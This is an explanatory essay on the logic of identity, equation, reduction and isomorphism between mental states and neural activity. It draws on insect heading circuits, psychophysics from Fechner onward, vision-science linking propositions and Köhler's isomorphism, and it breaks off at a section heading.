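# Identity, Equation, Reduction and Isomorphism between Mental States and Neural Network Activity

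## The four claims and how they differ in logic

A mental state is a condition of a mind, such as a pain, a belief or seeing red. Neural activity is the firing of cells in a brain. People connect the two through four different claims: that a pain *is* the firing of certain cells (identity), that a sensation *equals* some quantity in the nervous system (equation), that psychology *reduces to* neuroscience (reduction), and that an experience *has the same structure as* the activity that goes with it (isomorphism). Any one of these claims can be true where another is false.

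A small example helps distinguish the four claims. Suppose that an animal has eight groups of neurons arranged in a ring, and that each group fires when the animal faces a different compass heading (north, northeast, east and so on). As the animal turns to the right, activity passes from one group to the next, and after a full turn it returns to the group where it began. Suppose also that the animal can feel oriented north. The example doesn't depend on whether real insects feel anything, which is an open question.

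Insects have something close to this ring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes "compass neurons" in the fruit fly whose activity forms a single bump that moves around a doughnut-shaped brain region as the fly turns. The computer model in *A model of cue integration as vector summation in the insect brain* has eight columns of such cells, based on locust anatomy. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, recorded the bump in flies walking on an air-supported ball in darkness. In several flies the bump followed the turns closely, and it could stay in place for several seconds when a fly stopped. A real bump has some width, which the simplest version of the example ignores by letting only one group fire at a time.

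The four claims about the ring are these:

1. Identity: feeling oriented north is the activity of the north group.
2. Equation: the heading that a formula computes from the activity equals the heading that the animal feels.
3. Reduction: the rules of orientation follow from the wiring. One such rule is that an animal which feels oriented north, and then turns right through a right angle, feels oriented east.
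4. Isomorphism: neighbouring headings go with neighbouring groups.

### Activation vectors and state spaces

All four claims require a way to describe the ring's activity at a given moment. A list of eight numbers is enough, with one number for each group, going clockwise from north. When only the north group fires, the list is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and when only the northeast group fires, it is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This list is called an activation vector. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, these eight numbers specify a point in an eight-dimensional space, called the ring's state space. Each possible pattern of activity is one point in this space, and a change in activity is a movement from one point to another.

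The same description applies to an artificial neural network, a computer program made up of units that each hold one number, called an activation. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit connected to it by a weight (the strength of the connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. A large network has far more than eight units, so its activation vectors are longer, but the idea is the same. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, treats both brain recordings and network activations as internal states that can be written as vectors.

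The distances between points in a state space depend on details such as the width of the activity bump. If only one group fires at a time, the point for north is as far from the point for northeast as from the point for south ($\sqrt{2}$ in both cases). If the groups on either side of the peak also fire at half strength, north becomes (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). Its distance is then 1 from northeast, about 1.6 from east and about 1.7 from south, so neighbouring headings now correspond to neighbouring points.

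### Identity, types and tokens

"Identical" has two meanings. Things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties, so two poodles are closer to being identical than a poodle and a Great Dane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* defines numerical identity as the relation that everything has to itself and to nothing else. The identity claim about the ring is that the feeling and the firing are numerically identical, one thing rather than two that happen to go together.

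By Leibniz's law, if A and B are numerically identical (one and the same thing), then whatever is true of A is true of B. Some writers also use the name for the converse, that things alike in all respects must be one thing. *Identity of indiscernibles* (Simons, 1998) reports that philosophers have often rejected the converse but widely accept the law in the sense used here. The law makes identity easy to refute in principle, because a single thing that is true of the feeling and false of the firing would show that they are two. Anyone who accepts the identity must also accept some odd-sounding conclusions. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, accepted such conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, he had to say that if a sensation is a certain brain process, and that process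 is between his ears, then so is the sensation. Likewise, if the north group sits at the front of the ring, feeling oriented north happens at the front of the ring.

Leibniz's law applies to things, whatever they are called. Swapping one name for another in a sentence can still turn a truth into a falsehood. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but it is true that "Hesperus" has eight letters and false that "Phosphorus" does. Swapping names can also change whether a statement about what someone knows is true. A visitor to a medical school may know that the professor of anatomy is giving a lecture without knowing that the dean is, even if the professor is the dean. So if a creature can know how it feels while knowing nothing about neurons, that does not show that the feeling is something over and above the neurons.

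An identity claim must also specify whether it is about types (kinds of events) or tokens (single events). C. S. Peirce coined the two terms in 1906. *Types and Tokens* (Liebesman) illustrates the distinction with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, which are particular inscriptions, but only two word types. In the ring, each occasion on which the animal feels oriented north is a separate token of one type of mental state. Type identity is the claim that this type of feeling is a type of neural activity. *Mind, identity theory of* (Hill, 2019) points out that this would require a one-to-one relation between mental and neural kinds. Token identity requires only that each episode be some neural event, so one animal's episode could be activity in a ring and another's could be activity in a very different circuit.

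### Equation

"Equation" has no settled technical use in this debate, and people speak of "equating" mind and brain for any of the four claims. Here it always means a claim that a mental quantity or description takes the same value as a neural one under a stated rule.

For the ring, the rule could be the population vector average, which Noorman and colleagues apply to their flies. Let $\theta_k$ be the heading that group $k$ prefers, in degrees clockwise from north, and let $a_k$ be its activity. The computed heading is the direction of an arrow whose northward part is $\sum_k a_k\cos\theta_k$ and whose eastward part is $\sum_k a_k\sin\theta_k$. If only the north and northeast groups fire, and they fire equally, the computed heading is 22.5 degrees. The equation claim is then that the animal feels itself to be facing 22.5 degrees.

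The equals sign in such a claim stands between two numbers. Two things can have the same number without being the same thing, just as two people can have the same income. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on identity points out that in a language too poor to distinguish people with the same income, "has the same income as" would behave just as "is identical with" does. A researcher who has measured one number on the mental side and one on the neural side is in a similar position, since they could not tell from the data whether the two things are identical or only their values match. In the earlier ring example, the values match without identity, because the narrow and wide bumps are different activation vectors that both give a computed heading of north.

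### Reduction

Reduction relates two theories by deriving or explaining the claims of one from those of a more basic one. In the ring, the less basic theory is a set of rules about orientation, and the more basic one describes cells and connections.

Noorman and colleagues carried out a derivation of this sort for small ring networks. In their model the strength of the connection between cells $j$ and $k$ is

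$$J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k)$$

The first term is negative and the same for every pair, so all cells inhibit one another. The second is positive for cells that prefer similar headings and negative for cells that prefer opposite ones. When both are strong enough, the cells near the peak keep each other active and silence the rest, forming a single bump of activity that persists without an outside signal about direction. Other connections, which vary with the sine of $\theta_j-\theta_k$ and with the animal's turning speed, push the bump around the ring.

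Two rules of orientation now follow, as mathematics. The bump stays where it is when the animal stops, and it moves in proportion to the turn when the animal turns. But they follow exactly only at special values of $J_E$. For a network of $N$ cells there are $N-3$ such values, which makes five for a ring of eight. At other values the bump drifts towards a few favoured headings and fails to register slow turns. The derivation thus gives the rule and also the conditions under which the rule breaks down. (Noorman and colleagues built the model to study what small rings can do, and do not offer it as a detailed account of the fly.)

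Still, the conclusion is only about a bump, because the description of the wiring doesn't mention feelings. A conclusion about how the animal feels oriented requires an added premise that connects feelings with bumps. Philosophers of science call such a premise a bridge law.

### Homomorphism and isomorphism

"Same structure" has an exact meaning in mathematics. Vernazzani, in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, sets out what anyone who uses it for mind and brain would have to supply. There must be two sets of elements, with relations defined on each: here, the set of headings with the relation "next to", and the set of groups with a relation that matches it. There must also be a function $h$ from one set to the other. It is a homomorphism if it carries the relations across, that is, if

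$$R(a_1,\dots,a_n)\ \text{implies}\ S(h(a_1),\dots,h(a_n))$$

where $R$ is a relation on the first set and $S$ its counterpart on the second. It is an isomorphism if, in addition, it pairs the elements one-to-one with none left over, and "implies" becomes "if and only if".

The ring meets the stricter condition when each heading goes with its own group (fifteen other pairings meet it too). Two small changes show how it can fail. If the compass has sixteen headings and each group responds to two adjacent ones, nearby headings still go with the same group or adjacent groups. The mapping is therefore a homomorphism, but one can no longer recover the exact heading from the group. With eight headings, the condition also fails if the ring of groups is cut between northwest and north and opened into an arc. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes that the compass neurons of locusts and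 bees form such an arc. The pairing is still one-to-one, and adjacent groups still go with adjacent headings, but the groups for northwest and north, which are adjacent headings, now lie at opposite ends. Adjacency carries over only from groups to headings, so this pairing is not an isomorphism. No other pairing would be one either, because an arc of eight groups has only seven adjacent pairs, while the ring of headings has eight.

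Choosing a different relation can restore the isomorphism. If the groups at the two ends of the arc excite each other as neighbours do, then the relation "excites" gives a closed loop of eight, although the tissue is the same. Vernazzani makes the point with a coffee mug and a doughnut, which differ in ordinary geometry but have the same structure in topology, where only features that survive stretching and bending count. He also argues that isomorphism can hold only between mathematical models, never between things in the world, because sets are abstract, just as a list of the people in a living room contains names and no people. That seems too strong, since a set can have neurons as its members. It is enough here that things are isomorphic only relative to a choice of elements and relations.

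### What follows from what

| Relation | Symmetric? | Can hold between two distinct things? | Relative to a chosen description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Yes | No | No |
| Equation | Yes, as regards the values | Yes | Yes: the rule and the units |
| Reduction | No | Yes: it relates two theories, which may describe one thing | Yes: how each theory is formulated |
| Homomorphism | No | Yes | Yes: the elements and relations |
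| Isomorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes: the elements and relations |

Peter Geach held that identity is relative too, so that A can be the same cat as B, or the same lump of tissue, but never simply the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his argument against absolute identity fails, and the dispute over mind and brain has in any case been about absolute identity.

The next table gives, for each claim on the left, whether its truth would guarantee the others.

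| If this holds | Identity? | Equation? | Reduction? | Isomorphism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | – | Only that each quantity equals itself | No | Only trivially |
| Equation | No | – | No | No |
| Reduction | Only if its links are identities | Only for quantities that it derives | – | No |
| Isomorphism | No | No | No | – |

Isomorphism does not imply identity, because different things can share a structure. Vernazzani's example is the sequence of years from some starting point, which is isomorphic to the natural numbers, but a year is not a number. Isomorphic structures share a form, so they are qualitatively identical in that respect. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hoped to infer from sameness of form that mind and brain are one, but that inference needs further argument. Isomorphism also does not explain anything by itself, since the shape of the mug, for example, does not explain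 the shape of the doughnut.

The opposite inference, from identity to isomorphism, is valid but nearly trivial. If the felt headings are the neural states, pairing each item with itself preserves every relation. Identity does not guarantee that two separate descriptions will match, such as a psychologist's record of how similar the headings feel and a physiologist's measurements of distances between cells. It also does not guarantee that every mapping of the set into itself preserves its structure in both directions. A mapping that sends all eight headings to north, for example, loses the differences between them. A mismatch between the two descriptions could count against identity by Leibniz's law, but only if both are accurate and concern the same relation.

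Isomorphism and equation can each hold without the other. If each felt heading is paired with the group one step clockwise from the right one, neighbours still go with neighbours, so the isomorphism is perfect, but every value is wrong by 45 degrees. If instead the eight groups are scattered at random through the brain, without changing which heading makes which group fire, the formula still returns the right heading, but groups that lie side by side no longer stand for adjacent headings.

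Whether a reduction includes an identity depends on the bridge laws that link mental states to neural activity. If the bridge law identifies feeling oriented north with a bump at north, the reduction includes an identity, but as a premise that needs support from outside the derivation. If the law states only that the feeling occurs whenever the bump is at north, the derivation is still valid, and a dualist, who thinks that mind and brain are two things, could accept every line of it. Identity is also possible without reduction. Every episode of feeling oriented could be some neural event, even if those events had so little in common that no general rule about orientation followed from any rule about cells.

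### What a state is made of and what it is about

We can use the four relations to answer two separate questions, and people often slide from one to the other when they argue. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the physical state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. In the ring, the vehicle is the firing of the north group and the content is that the animal faces north. The first question is how a mental state relates to its vehicle, such as whether feeling oriented north is the same thing as that firing. The second is how the vehicle relates to its content, such as what makes the firing stand for north rather than for east or nothing at all.

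"Neighbouring headings go with neighbouring groups" is ambiguous in this way. If the headings are felt headings, the claim compares experience with the brain. If they are the directions in which the animal's body points, it compares the brain with the world and does not involve experience. Equation has the same ambiguity. Noorman and colleagues compared the position of the bump with the fly's orientation on the ball. Their results are evidence about how well the activity tracks orientation, but not about whether the fly feels anything.

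Cases of error show that the two questions are separate. Suppose the animal walks in the dark until its bump has drifted, so that the north group fires while the body points northeast. If the animal feels oriented north, the felt heading still equals the computed one, so the identity claim is unaffected, but the representation is wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that a statistical link between an internal state and the world is not enough to classify the state as wrong. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, whose visual system carries as much information as anyone else's but who reaches to the wrong side.

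For this reason, many philosophers require more than information before they call a state a representation. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that other parts of the system could use, and whether those parts do use it. The north group might carry perfect information about heading but play no part in steering the animal. Whether it would then represent north depends on which notion of representation one adopts, and Baker and colleagues allow that there may be no single concept they would all accept. One can ask what an activation vector in an artificial network stands for, and whether the network uses it, without deciding whether the network has any experience.

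## Setting mental and neural quantities equal, from 1860

Gustav Theodor Fechner (1801–1887), a physicist in Leipzig, was the first to build a science around an equation for sensation. According to the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, he dated the idea to 22 October 1850. He thought one could measure an increase in a sensation's strength by the relative increase in physical energy needed to produce it. He spent the next ten years experimenting with lifted weights, brightness, and distances seen or felt on the skin. He called the science psychophysics. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) quotes his aim as an "exact theory" of how the physical and psychological worlds depend on each other.

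### Fechner's logarithmic law

In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Fechner started from Weber's law, named after the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber. Under this law, the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is a fixed fraction of the stimulus. Appalachian State University's *October 22, 1850*, a set of course notes, puts the fraction at about 4 percent for small lifted weights. A person can therefore distinguish 100 grams from about 104, and 1,000 grams from about 1,040, but not from weights any closer.

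This concerns only what people can tell apart. To get from there to the strength of a sensation, Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equally large step in sensation. Let $R_0$ be the lightest weight that a person can feel. After $n$ steps of 4 percent the weight is $R = R_0 \times 1.04^n$, so the number of steps is

$$n=\frac{\log(R/R_0)}{\log 1.04}$$

If the sensation $S$ is proportional to the number of steps, then $S = k\log(R/R_0)$, which is Fechner's law. The constant $k$ depends on the units.

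Going from 100 grams to 200 takes 17.7 steps, and so does going from 1,000 grams to 2,000. So equal ratios between weights give equal differences in sensation. If the lightest weight a person could feel were 10 grams and the 4 percent held throughout, 100 grams would lie about 59 steps up the scale and 1,000 grams about 117, so 1,000 grams should feel only twice as heavy as 100.

The weak point is the assumption that the steps are equal. Fechner defended it in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887) on the general principle that all measurement adds up magnitudes that someone has judged equal, and that $n$ of them make a magnitude $n$ times as large. But a person who can only just tell 100 grams from 104, and 1,000 from 1,040, has not judged the two differences in heaviness to be equal. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly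 and got a different law. Felt heaviness rose roughly as the weight to the power 1.45, so doubling a weight made it feel more than twice as heavy. His critics doubted that such numbers measure sensation, but the disagreement shows that the law one gets depends heavily on how one measures the mental side.

### Outer and inner psychophysics

Fechner's law has no neural quantity in it. It belongs to what he called outer psychophysics, which relates the stimulus to the sensation. Inner psychophysics was to relate the sensation to the brain process that immediately underlies it, and only that would be an equation between mind and brain. (Some writers, including one in the British magazine *The Psychologist*, use "inner psychophysics" for the link from the stimulus to the nerves and brain.)

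Fechner had no way to measure the brain process, and the outer law does not determine the inner one. Let $E$ be the amount of activity in the relevant part of the brain. If $E$ is proportional to the stimulus, then sensation must grow as the logarithm of $E$, which is what Fechner believed. If the nerves compress the signal, so that $E$ grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, then sensation is proportional to $E$. Both possibilities predict the same results in every experiment with weights.

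Fechner also had a view of what mind and body are, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gustav Theodor Fechner* (2020) describes as a theory of two standpoints. A person appears to himself inwardly as a mind and to others outwardly as a body, but what appears is the same thing. Fechner illustrated this with two clocks that always agree. Someone might be moving the hands of both, or their maker might have built each to keep perfect time alone, but he said the simplest possibility is that they are really one clock.

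The logarithmic law and this view do not depend on each other. The law is derived from people's ability to discriminate weights and the assumption of equal steps, both of which someone could accept along with any of the explanations of the clocks. And mind and body could be two aspects of one thing even if sensation grew as the square root of the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fechner himself thought the book's results had little philosophical relevance. His readers also separated the law from his philosophy. Fechner also believed that plants and the universe as a whole have minds, but the psychologist Edwin Boring remarked a century later that it was the psychophysics that attracted attention.

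### Mach's principle and Müller's axioms

Fechner's successors had no access to the brain process, so they looked for general rules that would let them infer it from experience. In 1865 the physicist Ernst Mach proposed one such rule, his principle of correspondence. As Vernazzani reports it, every psychological event has a corresponding physical event, and identical psychological events have identical physical ones. Mach later called the parallelism of the psychological and the physical a "heuristic principle", a guide for research.

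The psychologist Georg Elias Müller offered a longer list in 1896. The vision scientist Davida Teller quotes the first three of his five "psychophysical axioms" in her essay *Linking Propositions* (1984), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. They are, in substance:

1. Every state of consciousness rests on a material process, which Müller called the psychophysical process.
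2. Equal, similar or different sensations go with equal, similar or different processes, and the other way round. The more similar the sensations, the more similar the processes.
3. If a series of sensations changes in one direction, so does the series of processes. If a sensation can vary in $n$ directions, so can the process, and the other way round.

For example, a patch of colour can vary in hue, brightness and saturation (how vivid it is). By the third axiom, the brain process behind it must also be able to vary in three ways. The axiom therefore concerns how a whole set of sensations relate to one another, as well as how single values match. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later developed this idea about relations.

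Müller's "the other way round", the claim that equal sensations always come from equal processes, needs separate support. Even if equal processes always produce equal sensations, several different brain states might feel the same. Müller stated both directions, but he had to assume them as an axiom.

### Boring's step from correlation to sameness

In *The Physical Dimensions of Consciousness* (1933), Boring went further than Müller and treated a perfect correlation between a sensation and a neural event as identity. On his view, two events that always occur at the same time and in the same place are one event. A contemporary reviewer thought Boring was largely saying openly what other psychologists believed in secret.

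An ordinary scientific result, such as perfect agreement between a mental and a neural quantity, would not by itself settle whether the two are identical. In Fechner's clock example, we would expect perfect agreement if there is one clock, but also if there are two with a common cause or a reliable link between them.

An experiment can rule out some common causes. Suppose a flash of light makes certain cells fire and also produces a sensation by a separate route. As long as experimenters vary only the light, the firing and the sensation will correlate perfectly. To separate them, experimenters have to make the cells fire without the light, or silence the cells while the light is on. If the sensation changes with the firing, the light did not produce it by a wholly separate route.

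A law that links two distinct things is much harder to rule out. A dualist may hold that whenever these cells fire, a law of nature ensures that a sensation occurs at the same moment. This dualist expects the same outcome as an identity theorist from every experiment that stimulates or silences the cells. Similarly, the pressure and absolute temperature of a gas in a rigid, sealed tank rise and fall in fixed proportion, though they are different properties. An engineer can break that proportion by changing the volume. If the link between firing and sensation holds without exception, no comparable intervention can produce one without the other.

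Boring's condition about place doesn't help. Researchers can roughly time a sensation by asking people to report it, but the only reason to locate it among the firing cells is the belief that it is, or depends on, the cells' firing. Boring acknowledged that the known correlations were only in time, but thought they were sufficient.

Perfect correlation is still strong evidence against some views. If a type of sensation sometimes occurred without a certain type of neural event, the two types could not be identical. Where the correlation holds, identity needs a further argument, and later philosophers argued that it is simpler to posit one thing than two things and a law connecting them.

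### Linking propositions in vision science

By 1960 physiologists could record from single cells, and one of them, Giles Brindley, asked when a person's report of a sensation can count as evidence about those cells. He argued that reports and physiology belong to different realms of discourse, so any inference between them needs an explicit "linking hypothesis". The only general hypothesis he considered rigorous enough was that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the resulting sensations must also be indistinguishable.

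In practice scientists use it in reverse, inferring that if a person can tell two stimuli apart, the signals must differ somewhere. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, explain that this version is more useful because nobody can yet establish that two whole brain states are identical, but anyone can test whether a person discriminates two lights better than chance. Brindley called such observations Class A. Class B covers reports of how things look, such as whether a line seems tilted, and he found no equally secure link for these.

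Teller thought Brindley was too strict, because vision scientists constantly rely on links he would have excluded. She called all of them linking propositions and sorted the general ones into five families.

| Family | Basic proposition | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical neural states give identical sensations | Some lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look exactly alike, which suggested that the eye has only a few kinds of colour receptor |
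| Similarity | Similar neural states give similar sensations | Light from both ends of the spectrum looks reddish, so researchers assume that the two have similar neural codes |
| Mutual exclusivity | Neural states that exclude each other give sensations that never occur together | Nobody ordinarily sees red and green in the same spot, which suggests a channel that can signal only one of them at a time |
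| Simplicity | Simple neural states give simple sensations | A yellow with no trace of red or green suggests that the red–green channel is at its neutral point |
| Analogy | If neural data "look like" perceptual data, they explain them | The curve for sensitivity in dim light resembles the curve for absorption by the pigment in the rods |

Most of the examples infer the neural state from the sensation. This is risky because two lights may affect the receptors differently and still look the same, if later stages lose the difference. Teller therefore made the weaker claim that if a person cannot distinguish two stimuli, their signals must become indistinguishable somewhere in the visual system, at or before the "bridge locus". She and Edward Pugh used this term for the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of perception. She thought that even at the bridge locus, several neural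 states probably correspond to each sensation.

Mutual exclusivity has a similar problem. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported that some people saw a reddish green under highly unnatural conditions. If so, red and green exclude each other at an early stage of processing, and the neurons at the bridge locus can represent both at once.

Analogy is the loosest family, and the most relevant to equations, because it starts from two curves with the same shape. Teller was wary of it. Where a bright area shades gradually into a dark one, people see Mach bands, an extra bright band and an extra dark band at the edges of the ramp. Some cells in the cat's retina fire most and least at about the corresponding places, and textbooks offered this as the explanation. Teller asked whether the same rule would predict how bright other patterns look, whether neighbouring cells are alike enough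 for the firing pattern to stand out across a row of them, and how that pattern survives later stages of processing. Without answers, the explanation amounts to assuming a little observer in the head who looks at the retina and sees bands there.

### Night vision and rhodopsin

These questions have much better answers for the match between night vision and the pigment rhodopsin. In very dim light, people see with their rods, receptor cells that contain rhodopsin. To measure sensitivity, researchers keep observers in the dark until their eyes have adapted, then show them faint lights of different wavelengths and find the least energy at which they can detect each one. The less energy they need, the more sensitive the eye is to that wavelength. To compare this sensitivity with the pigment's absorption, chemists extract rhodopsin from rods and measure how much light of each wavelength it absorbs.

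The raw curves have similar shapes but do not quite match. Sensitivity peaks at about 507 nanometres, in the blue-green, while human rhodopsin absorbs most strongly at a little under 500. Two effects account for most of the gap. The lens of the eye absorbs more light at short wavelengths, so less of it reaches the rods. Photons of shorter wavelength also carry more energy, so a given amount of energy contains fewer of them. Researchers can measure the lens's absorption separately and calculate the number of photons from the wavelength. Correcting for both effects brings the peaks within a few nanometres of each other.

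The curves should match because a rod's response to a photon it has absorbed doesn't depend on the photon's wavelength. If rhodopsin absorbs half as much light at one wavelength as at another, twice as many photons at the first wavelength will have the same effect. With only one kind of receptor at work, people should also be unable to distinguish any two wavelengths once their intensities are adjusted to have the same effect on that receptor. In very dim light, people do lose the ability to tell colours apart.

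This is about as good an equation as the field has. Yet nobody concludes that seeing a faint light *is* the absorption of photons by rhodopsin. Absorption happens in the retina, and Teller and Pugh thought that most of their colleagues would place the basis of perception further in, since the right stimulation of the brain should produce the same perception without a retina. Boring could fairly reply that the correlation isn't perfect, because the pigment also absorbs light in an eye whose optic nerve has been cut. If so, a match between two curves, however close, isn't the kind of correlation he needed.

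### Single neurons and the perception of motion

William Newsome, Kenneth Britten and J. Anthony Movshon looked for a match further into the brain, in a region of the monkey's visual cortex called MT. Most neurons there respond strongly to motion in one direction and weakly to motion in the opposite direction. The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots in which some dots moved together while the rest appeared at random. They reported the direction of the shared motion with an eye movement, and the task was harder when a smaller percentage of the dots moved together.

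In work published from 1989 onwards, Newsome and his colleagues recorded a neuron in MT while the monkey did the task. They matched the size, speed and direction of the dots to the neuron's preferences, so that they could test the neuron and the monkey on the same problem in the same trials. They could then calculate a threshold for each, which was the percentage of dots that had to move together to reach 82 percent correct.

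A neuron doesn't make choices, so the researchers needed a rule to calculate its threshold. They took its spike counts (the number of times it fired) on trials with motion in its preferred direction and on trials with motion in the opposite direction, and calculated how often a count from the first set would exceed a count from the second. If the counts were 30, 34 and 40 for preferred motion and 25, 28 and 32 for opposite motion, the preferred count would be higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. Someone who used only the counts to judge which trial in each pair had the preferred motion would therefore be right 89 percent of the time.

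The neurons did about as well as the animals. In a full report in 1992 on 216 neurons from three monkeys, the neuron's threshold was on average about 1.2 times the monkey's, and some neurons were more sensitive than the monkey. This was surprising because MT contains many such neurons, and averaging over them should remove much of their random variation and make the animal far more sensitive than any one of them. A likely explanation is that neighbouring neurons vary together, which limits the benefit of averaging. The similar thresholds therefore don't show that the monkey relied on the recorded neuron, or on any single neuron.

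The match also depends on keeping the display within narrow limits, because a neuron's firing rate alone is not enough to identify what the animal is looking at. Teller describes an experiment by Peter Lennie and Movshon in which gratings (striped patterns) of different orientation, spacing and contrast produced identical responses in a neuron of the cat's visual cortex. Equating one neuron's firing rate with the perceived direction or strength of motion in general would therefore be a mistake.

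Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) stimulated MT with an electrode to find out whether its activity affects the monkey's choice. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie close together, so a weak current can excite a group of them at once. They turned the current on in half the trials, in random order, and showed the same dots with and without it. In about half of the 62 experiments, the current significantly shifted the monkey's choices, nearly always towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, as if more of the dots had been moving that way.

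This intervention tests for a common cause. If the dots had produced the firing and the choice by separate routes, the current should have made no difference. It is less certain that the current changed what the monkeys saw. Morgan and colleagues asked people whether the middle one of three blobs was above or below the line through the other two, and in one condition told them to answer "up" whenever they were unsure. Their responses shifted just as they would have if the blob had looked higher, with no measurable loss of precision. A shift in choices can therefore come from a change in how someone decides. A fixed habit of guessing cannot explain the monkeys' results, because the current was turned on and off at random. But the current could have affected their decisions without making the dots look different.

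### What an equation must show

A claim that a mental quantity equals a neural one needs a separate measurement of each. Fechner could not measure the brain process, and calculated the strength of a sensation from the same thresholds his law was meant to organise. In the rhodopsin case, researchers can measure the pigment in a test tube without knowing the observers' thresholds.

Researchers also have to fix the rule that relates the mental quantity to the neural one before they compare them. For any five different firing rates and any five brightness ratings, a polynomial of degree four or less converts the rates into the ratings exactly, even if someone made the ratings up. The same danger arises with probes, the small models that researchers train to read quantities off artificial networks. The corrections for the lens and for photon energy are persuasive because researchers had independent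 reasons for them and did not choose them to make the curves match.

The rule must then succeed on new cases. Teller gives a testable form of linking proposition: people perceive X whenever a set of neurons Y is in a set of states Z. Experimenters would collect the widest possible range of stimuli that produce X, and an equally varied range that do not, and check whether the neurons behave as predicted for all of them. Movshon (2013) places such testable claims at the core of the whole family of linking propositions, and singles out the question of which neurons belong to Y. The motion experiments tested a narrower claim, because the experimenters always chose dots that suited the neuron they were recording.

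An equation that passed all these tests would let a researcher predict a sensation from neural activity. If the mental side of the equation consisted of choices or discriminations, how those relate to what the person or animal experiences would remain an open question. Even if it used a true measure of experience, the equation would be consistent with both dualism and identity.

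## Isomorphism between experience and brain, from 1920

Wolfgang Köhler (1887–1967), who founded Gestalt psychology with Max Wertheimer and Kurt Koffka, wanted to match whole patterns in experience and the brain, rather than single values as an equation does. Müller's axioms had already paired similar sensations with similar brain processes. Köhler claimed that the order a person experiences in space is "always structurally identical with a functional order in the distribution of underlying brain processes". He called this psychophysical isomorphism, and Neisser (2002), in *Wolfgang Köhler*, describes it as perhaps Köhler's most fundamental commitment.

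Köhler's principle was meant to help psychologists infer brain processes from experience. In the 1920s they could record what reached a person's senses and what the person then did, but not what the brain did in between. If experience and brain process share a structure, a careful description of the experience also partly describes the process. Suppose someone looks at three dots in a row and sees the left two as a pair. The light from each dot reaches the eye separately, but by Köhler's principle the brain processes for the left two must be more closely connected with each other than with the process for the third. A physiologist would then know to look for interactions between the processes for the left two.

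An inference of this kind assumes the principle, so its results can't also count as evidence for it. According to Vernazzani, Köhler called isomorphism a postulate in 1938 and later a hypothesis that needed repeated empirical testing. To test isomorphism, researchers need to obtain evidence about the brain without assuming that isomorphism holds.

### Functional order

Because the principle refers to "functional" order, it does not require a picture in the head. A pencil held across the centre of gaze looks unbroken, although the neurons that respond to its two halves lie in opposite hemispheres. The centre of gaze also takes up far more of the visual cortex than an equally large area near the edge of vision. If experienced order had to match the layout of the tissue, people would see a split and badly distorted world.

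Functional order concerns which processes affect which others. Process B is functionally between A and C if A and C influence each other through B, wherever the three lie in the brain. The principle concerns only order, so nothing in the brain has to be green when a person sees a lawn.

In *An old Pseudoproblem*, Köhler applied the same idea to the question of why we see objects in front of us when seeing them depends on processes inside us. He thought this puzzle had misled even the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. He answered that "us" refers to two things. The physical body contains the brain, but the body that a person sees and feels is a percept, just as the object is. The object appears outside the seen body, and both percepts depend on brain processes that are outside each other, so nothing has to be projected from the brain back into the room.

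### The electrical field hypothesis

Köhler also had a specific idea about which brain processes have the right structure. He developed it while directing a primate station on Tenerife, where the First World War had stranded him, and published it in 1920 in a book on physical Gestalten. A Gestalt is a whole with properties that can't be derived from similar properties of its parts. Köhler wanted to show that such wholes exist in physics. Electric charge on a metal object is an example. Adding a little charge at one place rearranges all of the charge, in a way that depends on the shape of the whole object.

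Köhler proposed that electrical currents flow through the visual cortex as through a continuous medium, crossing the boundaries between cells, and that a person sees a shape because the currents have a corresponding pattern. This goes well beyond the principle of isomorphism, which would also allow the pattern to be in the firing of separate neurons.

The hypothesis offered a possible explanation for why perception tends to settle into simple, regular forms, since physical systems tend to settle into states of minimum energy. But the isomorphism had a gap, because energy was well defined while Köhler could not say what "simple" meant in perception. Neisser, who took Köhler's seminar at Swarthmore College in 1952, recalls that Köhler asked the students to define the word and that they had nothing useful to offer.

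The hypothesis did lead to the discovery of figural after-effects. A current can change how well its medium conducts, which alters the path of later currents, so Köhler expected that looking at one figure for a long time would change where people saw the next one. He and Hans Wallach found this effect in the 1940s. However, figural after-effects also appeared in depth perception and in other senses, and Neisser doubts that Köhler's currents are the best explanation.

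In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held looked for the currents with electrodes on the scalp over the visual cortex of awake people. As an object moved back and forth, the direction of the current changed with it, even when eye movements were controlled. This showed that there are currents related to what people look at, but it did not show that vision depends on the pattern of those currents, which could be a by-product of neurons firing. Testing whether vision depends on the pattern required disturbing the currents and seeing whether vision got worse.

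### Gold foil and mica plates

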